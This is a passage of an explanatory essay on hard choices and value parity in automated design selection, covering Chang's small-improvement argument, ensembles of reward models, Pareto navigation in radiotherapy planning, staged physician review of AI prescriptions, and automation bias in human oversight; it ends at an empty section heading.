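A buyer may compare two brackets carefully and still find neither better. Suppose the only brackets left are B (2.4 kg, $560) and D (4 kg, $280), and the buyer has no preference between them. A small price cut can test whether they are equally good. If they are, taking $10 off the price of B would make it better than D. If the buyer still has no preference after the cut, B and D were not equally good.

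The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the brackets, it has five steps:

1. B is neither better nor worse than D.
2. B at $550 is better than B at $560.
3. B at $550 is not better than D.
4. If B at $560 and D were equally good, either could replace the other in any comparison. Putting D in place of B at $560 in step 2 would make B at $550 better than D, which contradicts step 3.
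5. So B is not better than D, worse than D or equally good.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether steps 1 and 3 can both be true. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgements.

### What a single score leaves out

A utility function gives every design a number for how much someone values it, so using one means assuming that all options can be ranked, which economists call completeness. A weighted sum, the Delft group score and TurboAgent's reward all depend on this assumption.

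No single price per kilogram can represent the buyer, who is undecided both before and after the discount. B weighs 1.6 kg less and originally cost $280 more, so a buyer with no preference at that price would value a kilogram saved at $175. After the discount, B costs $270 more, so having no preference would mean valuing it at $168.75.

A Bayesian model of the kind Huber and colleagues used allows for inconsistent answers but still assumes that each design has one underlying value. If the buyer chose B half the time, the model would treat the brackets as equally valuable. With the earlier setting of $50 for how often people make mistakes, it would then predict that the buyer chooses B 55% of the time after a $10 discount and 88% of the time after a $100 discount. Only the larger discount would show within a few answers that the model was wrong.

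Pareto optimality doesn't identify the problem either. B and D are both Pareto-optimal for each of these buyers:

| Buyer | B at $560 or D | B at $550 or D |
|---|---|---|
| Values a kilogram at $500 | Prefers B | Prefers B |
| Values a kilogram at $175 | Finds them equal | Prefers B |
| Faces a hard choice | No preference | No preference |

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) presents a formal model that separates conflict from indifference by adding up the reasons for each option without subtracting one total from the other. With equal weights and range normalisation, B's lower mass counts 0.2 in its favour and D's lower cost counts 0.2 in D's. The difference between their weighted sums is zero, as it would be for two identical brackets. In Flanigan and Si's model, the choice between B and D can count as conflict because each has 0.2 in its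 favour, whereas two identical brackets have zero each and count as indifference.

### Parity and commitment

Chang argues that such options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She says the lack of a common unit can't be what makes a choice hard, because a lifetime achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even though nobody can measure both in the same unit. She also rejects the idea that the options can't be compared at all, because people choose rationally between careers or places to live.

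On her account, a difference in value can have both a size and a direction. The difference favours the better option if there is one, is zero if the two are equal, and is real but favours neither if they are on a par. Options can be on a par when they are close in overall value but very different in kind. An example might be two office layouts, one with good views from every desk and the other with each team close to the colleagues it needs. Mass and cost are a poor example for an airline, because it can convert both into money.

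Chang thinks a person can settle a hard choice by commitment, which means putting their will behind some feature of an option and so creating a new reason to choose it. A bicycle maker might commit to lightness and so gain a reason to choose B. People can also drift, for example by taking the easiest option without committing to any of its features. She considers both responses rational and applies the idea even to choosing a toaster oven.

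In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that choose for people should recognise hard choices and ask for human input. She thinks that two options being on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin, although an outside reason such as saving time might. It is less clear why a machine shouldn't drift on someone's behalf if drifting is rational. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares the machine to parents who make all of their child's decisions. Each decision may be acceptable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. This objection is stronger for career choices than for the choice of one bracket, though it might apply to a studio whose software gradually determined the character of all its products.

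Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces a problem to one number, but Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that human values don't always allow this. His main example is fairness. He considers some definitions of fairness to be on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

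In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how optimisers work. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal, so the term covers more cases than Chang's parity.

The identification problem is that current AI agents can't recognise trade-offs that no calculation can settle. Scalarisation always produces a winner or a tie. Pareto optimisation lists both options, and no later step separates the hard choices from the easy ones. Measuring how evenly a program's probabilities are spread doesn't help, because an even spread can also come from a tie or from missing information.

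Wang describes three consequences of there being no exact correct balance between two values, such as efficiency and fairness. No set of weights can align a system with them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a grave decision hard. And records of past choices become unreliable evidence of what people value. If a buyer took D, a stand-in trained on that purchase would infer that a kilogram is worth at most $175 to them. But the buyer may have picked D arbitrarily, or made up their mind only through long deliberation.

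Some evidence suggests that forced answers hide indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult. Flanigan and Si then simulated undecided people who had to answer anyway, and who did so by flipping a coin, following their most important priority or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The weights learned from these answers were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but decisions based on them lost little value on average. These results suggest that forced answers are more harmful when someone wants to know what people value than when they only need a reasonable choice. However, the simulated people had exact underlying weights, so the test assumed that a best option always existed.

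Language models complicate Wang's argument because their output can describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that they are predicting what people would say, without weighing any objectives of their own. In practice, they also tend to supply rankings that the stated preferences don't support. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a ranking of single items and asked which of two sets of items was preferable. When the ranking didn't determine an answer, the models nearly always chose the set containing the best single item, even when that item was alone in its set and the other set had 20. Their answers rarely identified this as an assumption.

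Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when it had enough information. These tests involved missing information rather than parity, and all four models have since been superseded. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most of the models it tested. A stand-in that ranks every pair will rank B and D even when the buyer can't, and the buyer needs to know that the ranking came from the stand-in.

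### Several sets of weights instead of one

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models that each use slightly different but acceptable weights. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent chooses it; otherwise, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who explain incommensurability as the existence of several permissible rankings. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a related "multi-utility" tradition in economics that gives up completeness but keeps transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

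Each model can use a different price per kilogram for the brackets. The table shows cost plus the value of the mass, so the lowest total is best.

| Price of a kilogram | B | C | D | Best of A to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $800 | $700 | $680 | D |
| $150 | $920 | $850 | $880 | C |
| $200 | $1,040 | $1,000 | $1,080 | C |
| $250 | $1,160 | $1,150 | $1,280 | C |
| $300 | $1,280 | $1,300 | $1,480 | B |

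Suppose the buyer considers any price from $150 to $250 reasonable. B then ranks above D in some models and below it in others, and B would have to become more than $40 cheaper to rank above D in all of them. A $10 discount doesn't settle the comparison, just as in the small-improvement test. But if C is also available, it ranks first in every model and the buyer has no hard choice. So a person may not have to choose from a front even when two designs on it are hard to compare.

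With a range of $100 to $300, three different brackets rank first, depending on the model, but every model still rules out A and E. The method can also miss designs such as bracket X (3.4 kg, $355), which no weighted sum selects. A safer rule, which would keep X, is to discard a design only if a single other design beats it at every price in the range.

Wang does not test the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, though that would hardly matter for a list of brackets. A bigger difficulty is that someone still has to set the range, and a range that starts at exactly $150 is no less precise than a single price. The ensemble also doesn't show why the models disagree. Robust optimisation, which Boresta and colleagues used, also considers a range of weights. Wang stresses that it assumes a correct but unknown set of weights, while the ensemble assumes that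 no such set exists. Both assumptions would produce the same table, so the buyer has to supply the reason for using a range.

### Who can settle the choice

Wang's resolution problem would remain even if a system could recognise hard choices. To resolve one, in Wang's sense, an agent must develop a preference through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider their goals. A program can flip a coin or return to a single set of weights, but neither resolves the choice. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its own objectives as freely as people do. Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build such technology, because an agent that changed its objectives might adopt harmful ones.

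Asking a person avoids this risk but isn't always practical. A self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger about every hard trade-off, and constant questions would defeat the purpose of automating the task. Wang suggests concentrating on decisions that are neither very frequent nor very fast. Choosing a finished design usually fits that description, but the thousands of comparisons inside an optimisation run do not.

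This is one of Wang's objections to Chang's proposal that a machine should stop and wait for human input. Wang also complains that Chang and Goodman don't engage closely with specific technologies. Goodman discusses two kinds of machine learning, but wrote before ChatGPT. Wang adds that neither philosopher offers a constructive solution or explains why AI must recognise hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary software that can't. Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, although current AI doesn't respond to reasons.

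The last complaint no longer fully applies to Chang. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simplified systems that flag hard choices. In recruitment, for example, a system would prompt the hiring committee to clarify its values, and its answer would also shape how the algorithm works in future.

People might instead commit in advance by programming a rule such as "choose B over D". Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that this would work. The rule would settle the choice between B and D, but a slightly better version of D could create a new hard choice. They also point out that parity isn't transitive. B at $550 and B at $560 can both be on a par with D, although the cheaper B is clearly better. A program that learned parity from examples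 would therefore need labels for pairs of designs, and the 359 motors in the study by Cibulski and colleagues form 64,261 pairs.

### Perhaps the buyer just doesn't know

Chang argues that some choices remain hard even when no information is missing. Someone who has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie knows which tastes better to them, if either does, but may still rank neither first, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. This is a reply to the objection that B or D really is better and the buyer hasn't worked out which, perhaps because they don't know how much fuel a lighter bracket saves or how long each will last.

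*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish true incomparability from vagueness, where the meaning of "better than" has unclear boundaries. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, go further and argue that any two things that can be good to any degree are comparable, meaning that one must be at least as good as the other. They argue that several obviously valid patterns of inference depend on this principle. They also support it with a second principle, that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject the arguments based on this second principle, so the dispute remains open.

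A design team can make progress without settling this question. It can ask the buyer what else they need to know to decide. If the buyer names fuel savings, the team should calculate them. If the buyer has all the relevant figures and can't think of anything else, more data probably won't help. People often construct preferences when asked, so the buyer may form one during this conversation, which is close to what Chang means by commitment.

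### Picking one anyway

Many hard choices don't deserve much deliberation. Wang sees nothing wrong with choosing arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat such options as good enough, "flip a coin" and move on. Chang disagrees in principle, but she makes an exception for saving time, which would cover most choices between bracket designs.

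A series of arbitrary picks can still leave the company worse off. A program might swap B at $550 for D, and later swap D for B at $560. Each swap is between options on a par, but the company ends up with the same bracket for $10 more. Keeping a record of earlier picks prevents this.

A firm also has to order one bracket by a certain date, even if philosophers haven't settled the question of parity, but it can be honest about how it chose. If the record says "We had no preference and took D because it was in stock", a later engineer will know that the choice is open to change. If it instead shows a score of 81 for D and 80 for B, the engineer may think there was a reason to prefer D when there was none. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang criticises the common practice of adjusting weights until the results look acceptable, because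 it ignores hard choices.

### Parity between reactor designs

Some writers on value-sensitive design have applied parity to engineering. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn originated, aims to account for human values throughout the design process but has no agreed method for resolving conflicts between those values. In one simplified example, a pebble-bed nuclear reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, a molten-salt reactor scores 3 and 9, and there is no rate for converting points on one scale into points on the other.

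The pebble-bed reactor is the better choice if a security score of 3 is unacceptable, and the molten-salt reactor is better if sustainability matters above all. Otherwise, the two may be on a par, and a committee could choose the molten-salt reactor by committing to a green identity. Such a commitment can't justify an option that the other reasons already rule out, such as an unsafe reactor.

When both designs are acceptable and neither is better, as in cases of parity, a stakeholder survey can show which one the group is willing to commit to. It doesn't prove that the more popular design is better. The people affected should generally have a say in the group's commitment. For a social media feed, those people might be the users or society as a whole.

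The lack of an exchange rate in the example does not by itself establish parity, because on Chang's own account options without a common unit can still be easy to rank. The committee should therefore try the small-improvement test, for example by asking whether a security score of 3.5 would settle the choice. It also needs a safeguard against members who announce a green commitment only after they have picked a reactor.

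### If parity is real, and if it isn't

If parity is real, a design system that always returns one best design will sometimes misrepresent the buyer's preferences. It should be able to return several designs and state the trade-off between them. Asking the buyer more questions to find an exact exchange rate between the objectives would waste time, because there isn't one. For an important choice, someone with the authority to commit should decide. For a minor one, the system can pick any design on the shortlist, as long as it records the pick as arbitrary.

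If parity isn't real, one design is best or several are tied, even when nobody can tell. Better information could then settle the choice, and a well-trained stand-in could in principle get it right. The buyer can also calculate how much a mistake could lose. If the true price of a kilogram lies between $150 and $250, choosing B over D loses at most $40, while choosing D over B could lose $120. B is therefore the safer choice for a buyer who has an exact price but doesn't know it. A buyer with no exact price has much weaker grounds for choosing B, because those losses don't measure a mistake.

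## How often does a person need to be asked?

A buyer who has an exact price for a kilogram can work it out and state it, so that no one has to guess. But this takes time, and nobody would want to repeat the question for every identical bracket. Between full delegation and approval of every design, a company has three options. It can let a person choose from the front each time, have them set the trade-off once for a class of similar cases, or ask them only when the answer could change the design.

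The best evidence on these arrangements comes from radiotherapy, where every patient needs a new design and hospitals treat many patients with the same disease. The design is a treatment plan, which sets the directions, shapes and strengths of the radiation beams. A plan that covers the tumour more fully usually exposes nearby healthy organs to more radiation. In prostate cancer, those organs are mainly the rectum and bladder. Doctors measure dose in gray (Gy), and a typical course gives the prostate about 60 Gy over 20 sessions.

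### Sliders for every patient

Planners traditionally adjust weights by trial and error until a plan looks acceptable. With Pareto navigation, they explore the patient's front instead. Bokrantz and Miettinen (2015), in *Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization*, explain that the software first computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ. The planner then moves a slider for each objective, and the software blends the plans into

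*x̄* = λ₁*x*₁ + … + λₘ*x*ₘ,

where the shares λ are never negative and add up to 1. Halfway between a plan that gives part of the rectum 20 Gy and one that gives it 30 Gy, the screen shows 25 Gy. Blending works because radiation doses add up, whereas an average of two bracket shapes might not carry the load. Planners generally find an acceptable plan within tens of minutes. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, had physicians do the navigating themselves for 22 patients.

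A blend usually falls slightly short of the front. Bokrantz and Miettinen cite studies with five to ten objectives, in which the error exceeded 10% with fewer than about 20 precomputed plans, and getting it below 5% took up to about 75 plans. To reduce the error, they start from the blend the planner picked and use a version of the reference-point formula to look for a plan at least as good on every objective. In tests on one prostate patient and one head-and-neck patient, this lowered the mean dose to healthy organs by 3.1 Gy on average.

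In principle, software can make such an improvement without asking anyone, because it involves no trade-off between the objectives. But a clinician may prefer the original plan for a reason the objectives leave out, such as the three-dimensional shape of the dose. A stricter version of the remedy, which also protects the clinical goals the original plan met, lowered the dose by 2.0 Gy.

The dose can change again when the software converts the chosen plan into settings that the treatment machine can deliver. This change can be large enough to compromise the choice the oncologist made with the sliders, so the oncologist should check the deliverable plan too.

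Asking every time doesn't guarantee a stable answer, even from specialists, because the choice can also depend on who makes it and what they see. In an experiment published in 2020, nine radiation oncologists and ten medical physicists rated pairs of plans for five prostate patients. Plans that better protected the rectum gave too little radiation to more of the target. The oncologists preferred plans that underdosed 2.5–4% of the target, while the physicists preferred 1–2.5%. When the participants also saw the fronts, they consistently chose plans that underdosed only 0.5–1%.

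### Priorities fixed for a class of patients

An oncologist can also answer once, before a particular patient arrives. Bijman, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Radiotherapy Planning for Patient-Specific Exploration of the Trade-Off*, describe a system at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam that plans from a "wish-list". The list contains hard constraints and a ranked series of objectives, many with a goal value. The software works through it as follows:

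1. Optimise the highest-ranked objective without violating any constraint.
2. Turn the value it reached into a new constraint, so that later steps can't undo it.
3. Optimise the next objective in the same way, and continue to the end of the list.

This is lexicographic ordering with goal values that count as good enough. In the prostate cancer list, covering the target comes before sparing the rectum, which comes before sparing the bladder. Bijman and colleagues report that tuning a list with the treating physician generally takes several weeks. After that, each plan takes one to two hours of computing and no manual work.

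One set of priorities doesn't always suit every patient. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports on 50 automatic plans that all started from the same constraints. Half met the clinical requirements at the first attempt, 40% needed a second attempt and 10% needed a third. Between attempts, the physicists adjusted the priorities of the organs for which the plan had not met the requirements.

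Experts can also disagree about the results. In *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*, two oncologists each ranked one manual and two automated plans for 20 patients without knowing which was which. One oncologist ranked one of the automated versions first for 80% of patients, and the other did so for 70%. However, they gave the same rank to only 38 of the 60 plans.

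### Calibrating an automatic planner with sliders

A list of priorities is hard to tune by trial and error, because each change requires a new plan. Wheeler, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Utilisation of Pareto navigation techniques to calibrate a fully automated radiotherapy treatment planning solution*, combined sliders with automatic planning at Velindre Cancer Centre in Cardiff. A person navigates the trade-offs for one or a few past patients, and the software then plans for new patients without further questions. The calibration has five steps:

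1. The team divides the goals into critical limits for healthy tissue, goals for the target, and trade-offs. Fixed rules settle any conflict between the critical limits and the target goals, so only the trade-offs need calibration.
2. For one group of trade-offs, such as those concerning the rectum, the software makes about five plans with different weights.
3. The operator moves a slider through these plans, watches the dose change, and stops at the best balance. The software stores that weight, and the operator moves on to the next group.
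4. A final slider scales all the trade-off weights together.
5. The team tests the settings on other past patients and repeats some of the navigation if necessary.

A stored weight would not by itself produce the same balance in every patient, since the rectum overlaps the target more in some than in others. While it plans, the software therefore revises each trade-off weight:

new weight = current weight × (intended penalty / current penalty).

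A goal's penalty is its weighted contribution to the total that the optimiser minimises. If the penalty for the rectum is twice the intended size, the software halves that goal's weight. The software also keeps each organ's dose goal slightly below the dose already achieved, so sparing the organ further always lowers that organ's penalty.

In *Evaluating the application of Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy treatment planning to prostate cancer* (Wheeler, Chu and colleagues, 2019), the Cardiff team compared the system with expert planners on 40 patients. Half needed treatment of the prostate and seminal vesicles, and half needed the more complex treatment of the prostate and pelvic lymph nodes. An expert made two plans for each patient, one under normal clinical conditions and one without time pressure. An oncologist then ranked these two plans and the system's plan without knowing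 which was which.

The oncologist rated the automatic plan at least as good as the normal manual plan for 39 of the 40 patients, and at least as good as the unhurried manual plan for 33. All 120 plans were clinically acceptable.

| | Prostate and seminal vesicles | Prostate and pelvic nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Slider navigations for calibration | 15, on one patient | More than 40, on six patients |
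| Reduction in hands-on planning time | 94% | 79% |
| Total planning time | Fell from 22.2 to 14.0 minutes | No significant change |

The time savings exclude calibration, in which computing the plans for a single navigation can take one to three hours. That effort is worthwhile only if many similar patients follow. Even with the automatic adjustment, the best weights for the complex treatment still varied with the patient's anatomy.

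For each kind of treatment, one oncologist both advised on the trade-offs and later judged the plans. This is suitable for testing whether the system can reproduce someone's priorities, but another oncologist might have ranked the plans differently.

*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of the system at two other institutions. Its operator could navigate several trade-offs at once. The Cardiff team calibrated the system to each institution's preferences on ten past patients, then made automatic plans for another 20. An oncologist and a planner at each institution compared these with the plans the patients had received, again without knowing which was which.

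At the first institution, the automatic plans lowered the mean rectum dose by 3.7 Gy, and the reviewers preferred 90% of them. At the second, the dose fell by 1.8 Gy and the reviewers preferred 65%. Across both institutions, reviewers preferred 31 of the 40 automatic plans. The high-dose region fitted the target less tightly than before, but both institutions had accepted this during calibration in return for a lower rectum dose.

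The first institution's manual plans had given a tight fit more priority than its staff wanted. After seeing the results, the staff changed their manual planning too, and rectum doses stayed lower. Setting a trade-off explicitly can therefore correct a habit that nobody had examined. The sliders offered further reductions in rectum dose, but neither institution moved far from its existing practice. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this to reasonable caution about changing treatment for a whole class of patients. Anchoring may also have contributed.

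A single calibration can carry over to other patients. Switching between two very different settings changed the mean rectum dose by 7.4 Gy in the patient used for navigation and by an average of 8.7 Gy in nine others. A poor initial choice therefore affects every later patient as well.

Who sets the weights may matter less, at least for simple cases. In *Inter-planner Variability in Expert Driven Pareto-guided Automated Planning Solutions* (Foster, Spezi and Wheeler, 2024), four professionals set three weights for each of eight prostate patients. They chose significantly different weights for two of the three goals, but none of the resulting dose differences was clinically significant. The other weights stayed at values from an approved protocol, which limited how far the plans could diverge.

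Systems that learn from past plans show a similar pattern. *Effects of model size and composition on quality of head‐and‐neck knowledge‐based plans* compared two models that reflected different physicians' preferences. The average differences in dose were about 1 Gy or less, against a target dose of 60–70 Gy.

### When the answer depends on the patient

Setting the trade-off once assumes that the same balance is best for everyone in the class. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong and recommend comparing their approach with navigation for each patient. Bijman and colleagues show how much patients can differ.

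Seven radiotherapy plans were made for each of 50 prostate cancer patients. The standard plan gave the intended dose to at least 99% of the target, which included a safety margin around the prostate and seminal vesicles. The other six allowed lower coverage in the part of the margin near the rectum, which reduced coverage of the whole target to as little as 90%, but they still fully covered the prostate and seminal vesicles. A statistical model then predicted each patient's risk of late bowel complications.

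In this model, diabetes multiplies the odds of a complication by about 1.8. When Bijman and colleagues assumed that all patients had diabetes, reducing coverage from 99% to 90% lowered the average predicted risk from 24.9% to 17.3%. For individual patients, the reduction ranged from 0.1 to 14.4 percentage points. Patients with similar risks under the standard plan could gain very different amounts. One patient whose rectum did not overlap the target gained almost nothing, so there was no reason to ask an oncologist about lower coverage for that patient.

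A hospital might be able to identify such patients before planning starts. *Predicting patient specific Pareto fronts from patient anatomy only* (2020) shows that software can quickly and accurately predict a prostate patient's front from the outlines of the target, rectum and body. The hospital could then use the standard plan unless the prediction showed that lower coverage would reduce the risk by at least, say, three percentage points. Someone would still have to choose that threshold by judging how much extra risk justifies taking an oncologist's time.

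### What an answer is worth

For the brackets, the value of asking can be calculated in dollars. Suppose a system believes that a kilogram is worth $100, $200 or $400 to the buyer, with equal probability. The table shows the cost plus the value of the mass for each of the three brackets that could be the best choice.

| Value of a kilogram | B | C | D | Best bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $800 | $700 | $680 | D |
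| $200 | $1,040 | $1,000 | $1,080 | C |
| $400 | $1,520 | $1,600 | $1,880 | B |
| Average | $1,120 | $1,100 | $1,213 | C |

Without asking, the best choice is C, with an expected total of $1,100. If the system learns the true value first, it can choose the best bracket in each row, and the expected total falls to

(680 + 1,000 + 1,520) / 3 = $1,067.

Asking is therefore worth about $33 per bracket. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. In general, if *L*(*x*, *v*) is the total for design *x* when a kilogram is worth *v*, it is

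min over *x* of E[ *L*(*x*, *v*) ] − E[ min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *v*) ],

where E means the average over the possible values of *v*.

The answer is worth about $333 for an order of ten brackets and about $333,000 for an order of ten thousand. If finding the answer takes $1,000 of an engineer's time, asking pays for itself above 30 brackets. This assumes that one answer covers the whole order. If ten thousand customers each buy one bracket for a different purpose, each answer is worth only about $33, so investigating each customer's needs for $1,000 would cost far more than it gains.

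A quick question can provide most of the benefit. Suppose the system only asks whether the buyer prefers B or C. A buyer who values a kilogram at $400 says B, and the others say C. If the answer is C, that bracket remains the best choice, with an expected total of $850. The overall expected total is then $1,073, so this question alone is worth $27 of the possible $33. Asking about C and D instead is worth $20. (The Bayesian method for choosing questions during a search compares pairs in a similar way.)

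Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to ask. If the possible values were $130, $200 and $260, C would be best in every case, so the answer wouldn't change the choice. A system that asked whenever it was unsure of the price would waste the buyer's time.

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and the one most likely to be wrong is that the system's initial probabilities are sound. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the bracket is for a spacecraft, where a kilogram is worth $5,000, and the other three values remain equally likely. The best choice without asking becomes B, and the value of asking rises from $33 to $214 per bracket. A system that overlooked spacecraft would therefore badly underestimate the value of asking.

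It also assumes that mass and cost are the only things that matter. An engineer looking at C might notice that a mechanic couldn't reach one of the bolts. A question about the price of a kilogram wouldn't reveal that, so showing someone the design can be worthwhile even when the price is certain.

The last assumption is that the buyer's preferences can be expressed as an exact trade-off between objectives. In a hard choice, no exact trade-off exists to be discovered, and a buyer whose answer depends on how the question is worded may not have one yet either. An oncologist has similar difficulty weighing a thinner safety margin against a lower risk of bowel complications. The calculation therefore suits routine parts better than treatment plans, though in both cases a question is useful only if some plausible answer would change the design.

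### Review that loosens in stages

A company can test these assumptions by approving every design at first and checking fewer as evidence builds up. A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 follows this pattern. The company Nolla Health lets software issue first prescriptions for acne treatments, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

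1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the software has escalated.

Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different review intervals and adds that the software can select only from preapproved treatments. The pilot excludes severe acne and does not currently offer oral drugs. These restrictions remove many of the cases where a physician's answer would matter most.

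A hundred cases is a small sample for such a test. If physicians agreed with only 92% of the prescriptions in the long run, the software would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. If one patient in a hundred suffered a serious adverse event, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that group. Physicians may also agree too readily with a prescription the software has proposed, much as people accepted random suggestions about jet-engine brackets.

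The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent months before the acne pilot began, objected that human review in staged designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A company that selects brackets this way could partly meet the objection by returning to full approval whenever the material, the customer or the use of the part changes, because agreement on car brackets is poor evidence that the system will choose well for an aircraft.

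## What human oversight requires when selection is automated

Returning to full approval for a new use helps only if the approver can tell a good choice from a bad one. Approval is also the last of several points at which someone can influence a design.

### Where a person can exercise control

| Point of control | What a person decides there | What is lost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Which quantities count | Delivery time never counts, so F is out even if it could arrive in a week |
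| Constraints | Which limits are firm | A $500 budget removes B, and nobody asks whether its lower mass is worth $160 |
| Candidate space | Which materials, shapes and processes the software may try | Nobody suggests another alloy or a different bolt position |
| Weights | What a kilogram is worth | The price comes from a rescaling formula or a language model's guess |
| Selection | Which Pareto-optimal design to take | Looks and ease of repair have no influence, and a hard choice passes as an easy one |
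| Final approval | Whether to build it | Nobody notices a blade with ten times the stress its metal can bear |

Software can now do much of the work at all six. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, present a system for designing mechanical parts from a typed request. It consists of four cooperating programs:

1. The Designer looks up relevant passages in handbooks, standards and past cases, then turns the request into a structured description.
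2. The Modeler writes code for a 3D model. A model that can read images compares the result with the description and corrects the code.
3. The Verifier writes and runs a structural simulation and extracts the main figures.
4. The Optimizer changes the dimensions to improve those figures, using the Modeler and Verifier to test each change.

A person can guide the process and edit the shape in plain language. The best time to step in may be right after the first step, because all the later checks can miss an omission made there. If the description doesn't mention that a mechanic has to reach a bolt, the Modeler can match the description perfectly and the Verifier can find the part strong enough, even if the bolt is out of reach.

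*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that the choice of model and training data limits which priorities an AI system can reflect, so the people affected may never get to compare the alternatives. It recommends formal channels for dissent before, during and after each commitment to particular values. A complaint first raised at final approval comes too late to change the objectives easily.

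### What the approver can see

Suppose a system gives mass and cost equal weights and returns bracket C. The approval screen shows a mass of 3 kg, a cost of $400, a pass on strength and the best score of all the candidates. The reviewer can check C against the budget and the strength requirement, but can't tell how many dollars a kilogram counts for in the score. The screen would show the same mass and cost whether that figure were $125 or $260. Displaying the weights would hardly help, because the dollar figure that equal weights imply depends on which other brackets are on the list.

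Now add C's two neighbours:

| Design | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.4 | 560 | 0.6 kg lighter for $160 more, or $267 per kg |
| C | 3.0 | 400 | – |
| D | 4.0 | 280 | 1 kg heavier for $120 less, or $120 per kg |

An engineer who works on family cars, where Ashby values saving a kilogram at $3–6, can see that choosing C over D means paying $120 to save one. A spacecraft engineer can see that $267 would save a kilogram, which is worth thousands of dollars on a spacecraft. The best brackets, E for the car and A for the spacecraft, are not on the screen, but both engineers know that C is wrong. The car engineer also knows to look for a cheaper bracket, and the spacecraft engineer for a lighter one.

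The neighbouring designs shown for comparison have to come from the Pareto front. If the screen showed C next to F, which is heavier and costs $600, C would look like a good choice even if it weren't. A system that selects both the design and the alternatives beside it can therefore make almost any choice look sensible. Even a fair set of neighbours won't reveal that the software didn't account for delivery time.

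### Why approval can be empty

A reviewer who has all the information may still defer to the machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

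| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. These were professionals doing their usual kind of work, whereas most participants in the jet-engine bracket experiment were students. Over-reliance may also be harder to detect in design than in mammography. A mammogram has a correct category, but no later test will show a mistake if a reviewer accepts C when B would have suited the buyer better.

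Reviewers under time pressure may sign off on decisions without examining them. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. In 1.2 seconds, a design reviewer could not read the masses and costs of three brackets.

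A good system can make its reviewers worse at spotting errors. If one design in 200 is bad and an engineer reviews ten a day, they will see a bad one about once a month. The rest of the time, they get little practice and learn that approving is safe.

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

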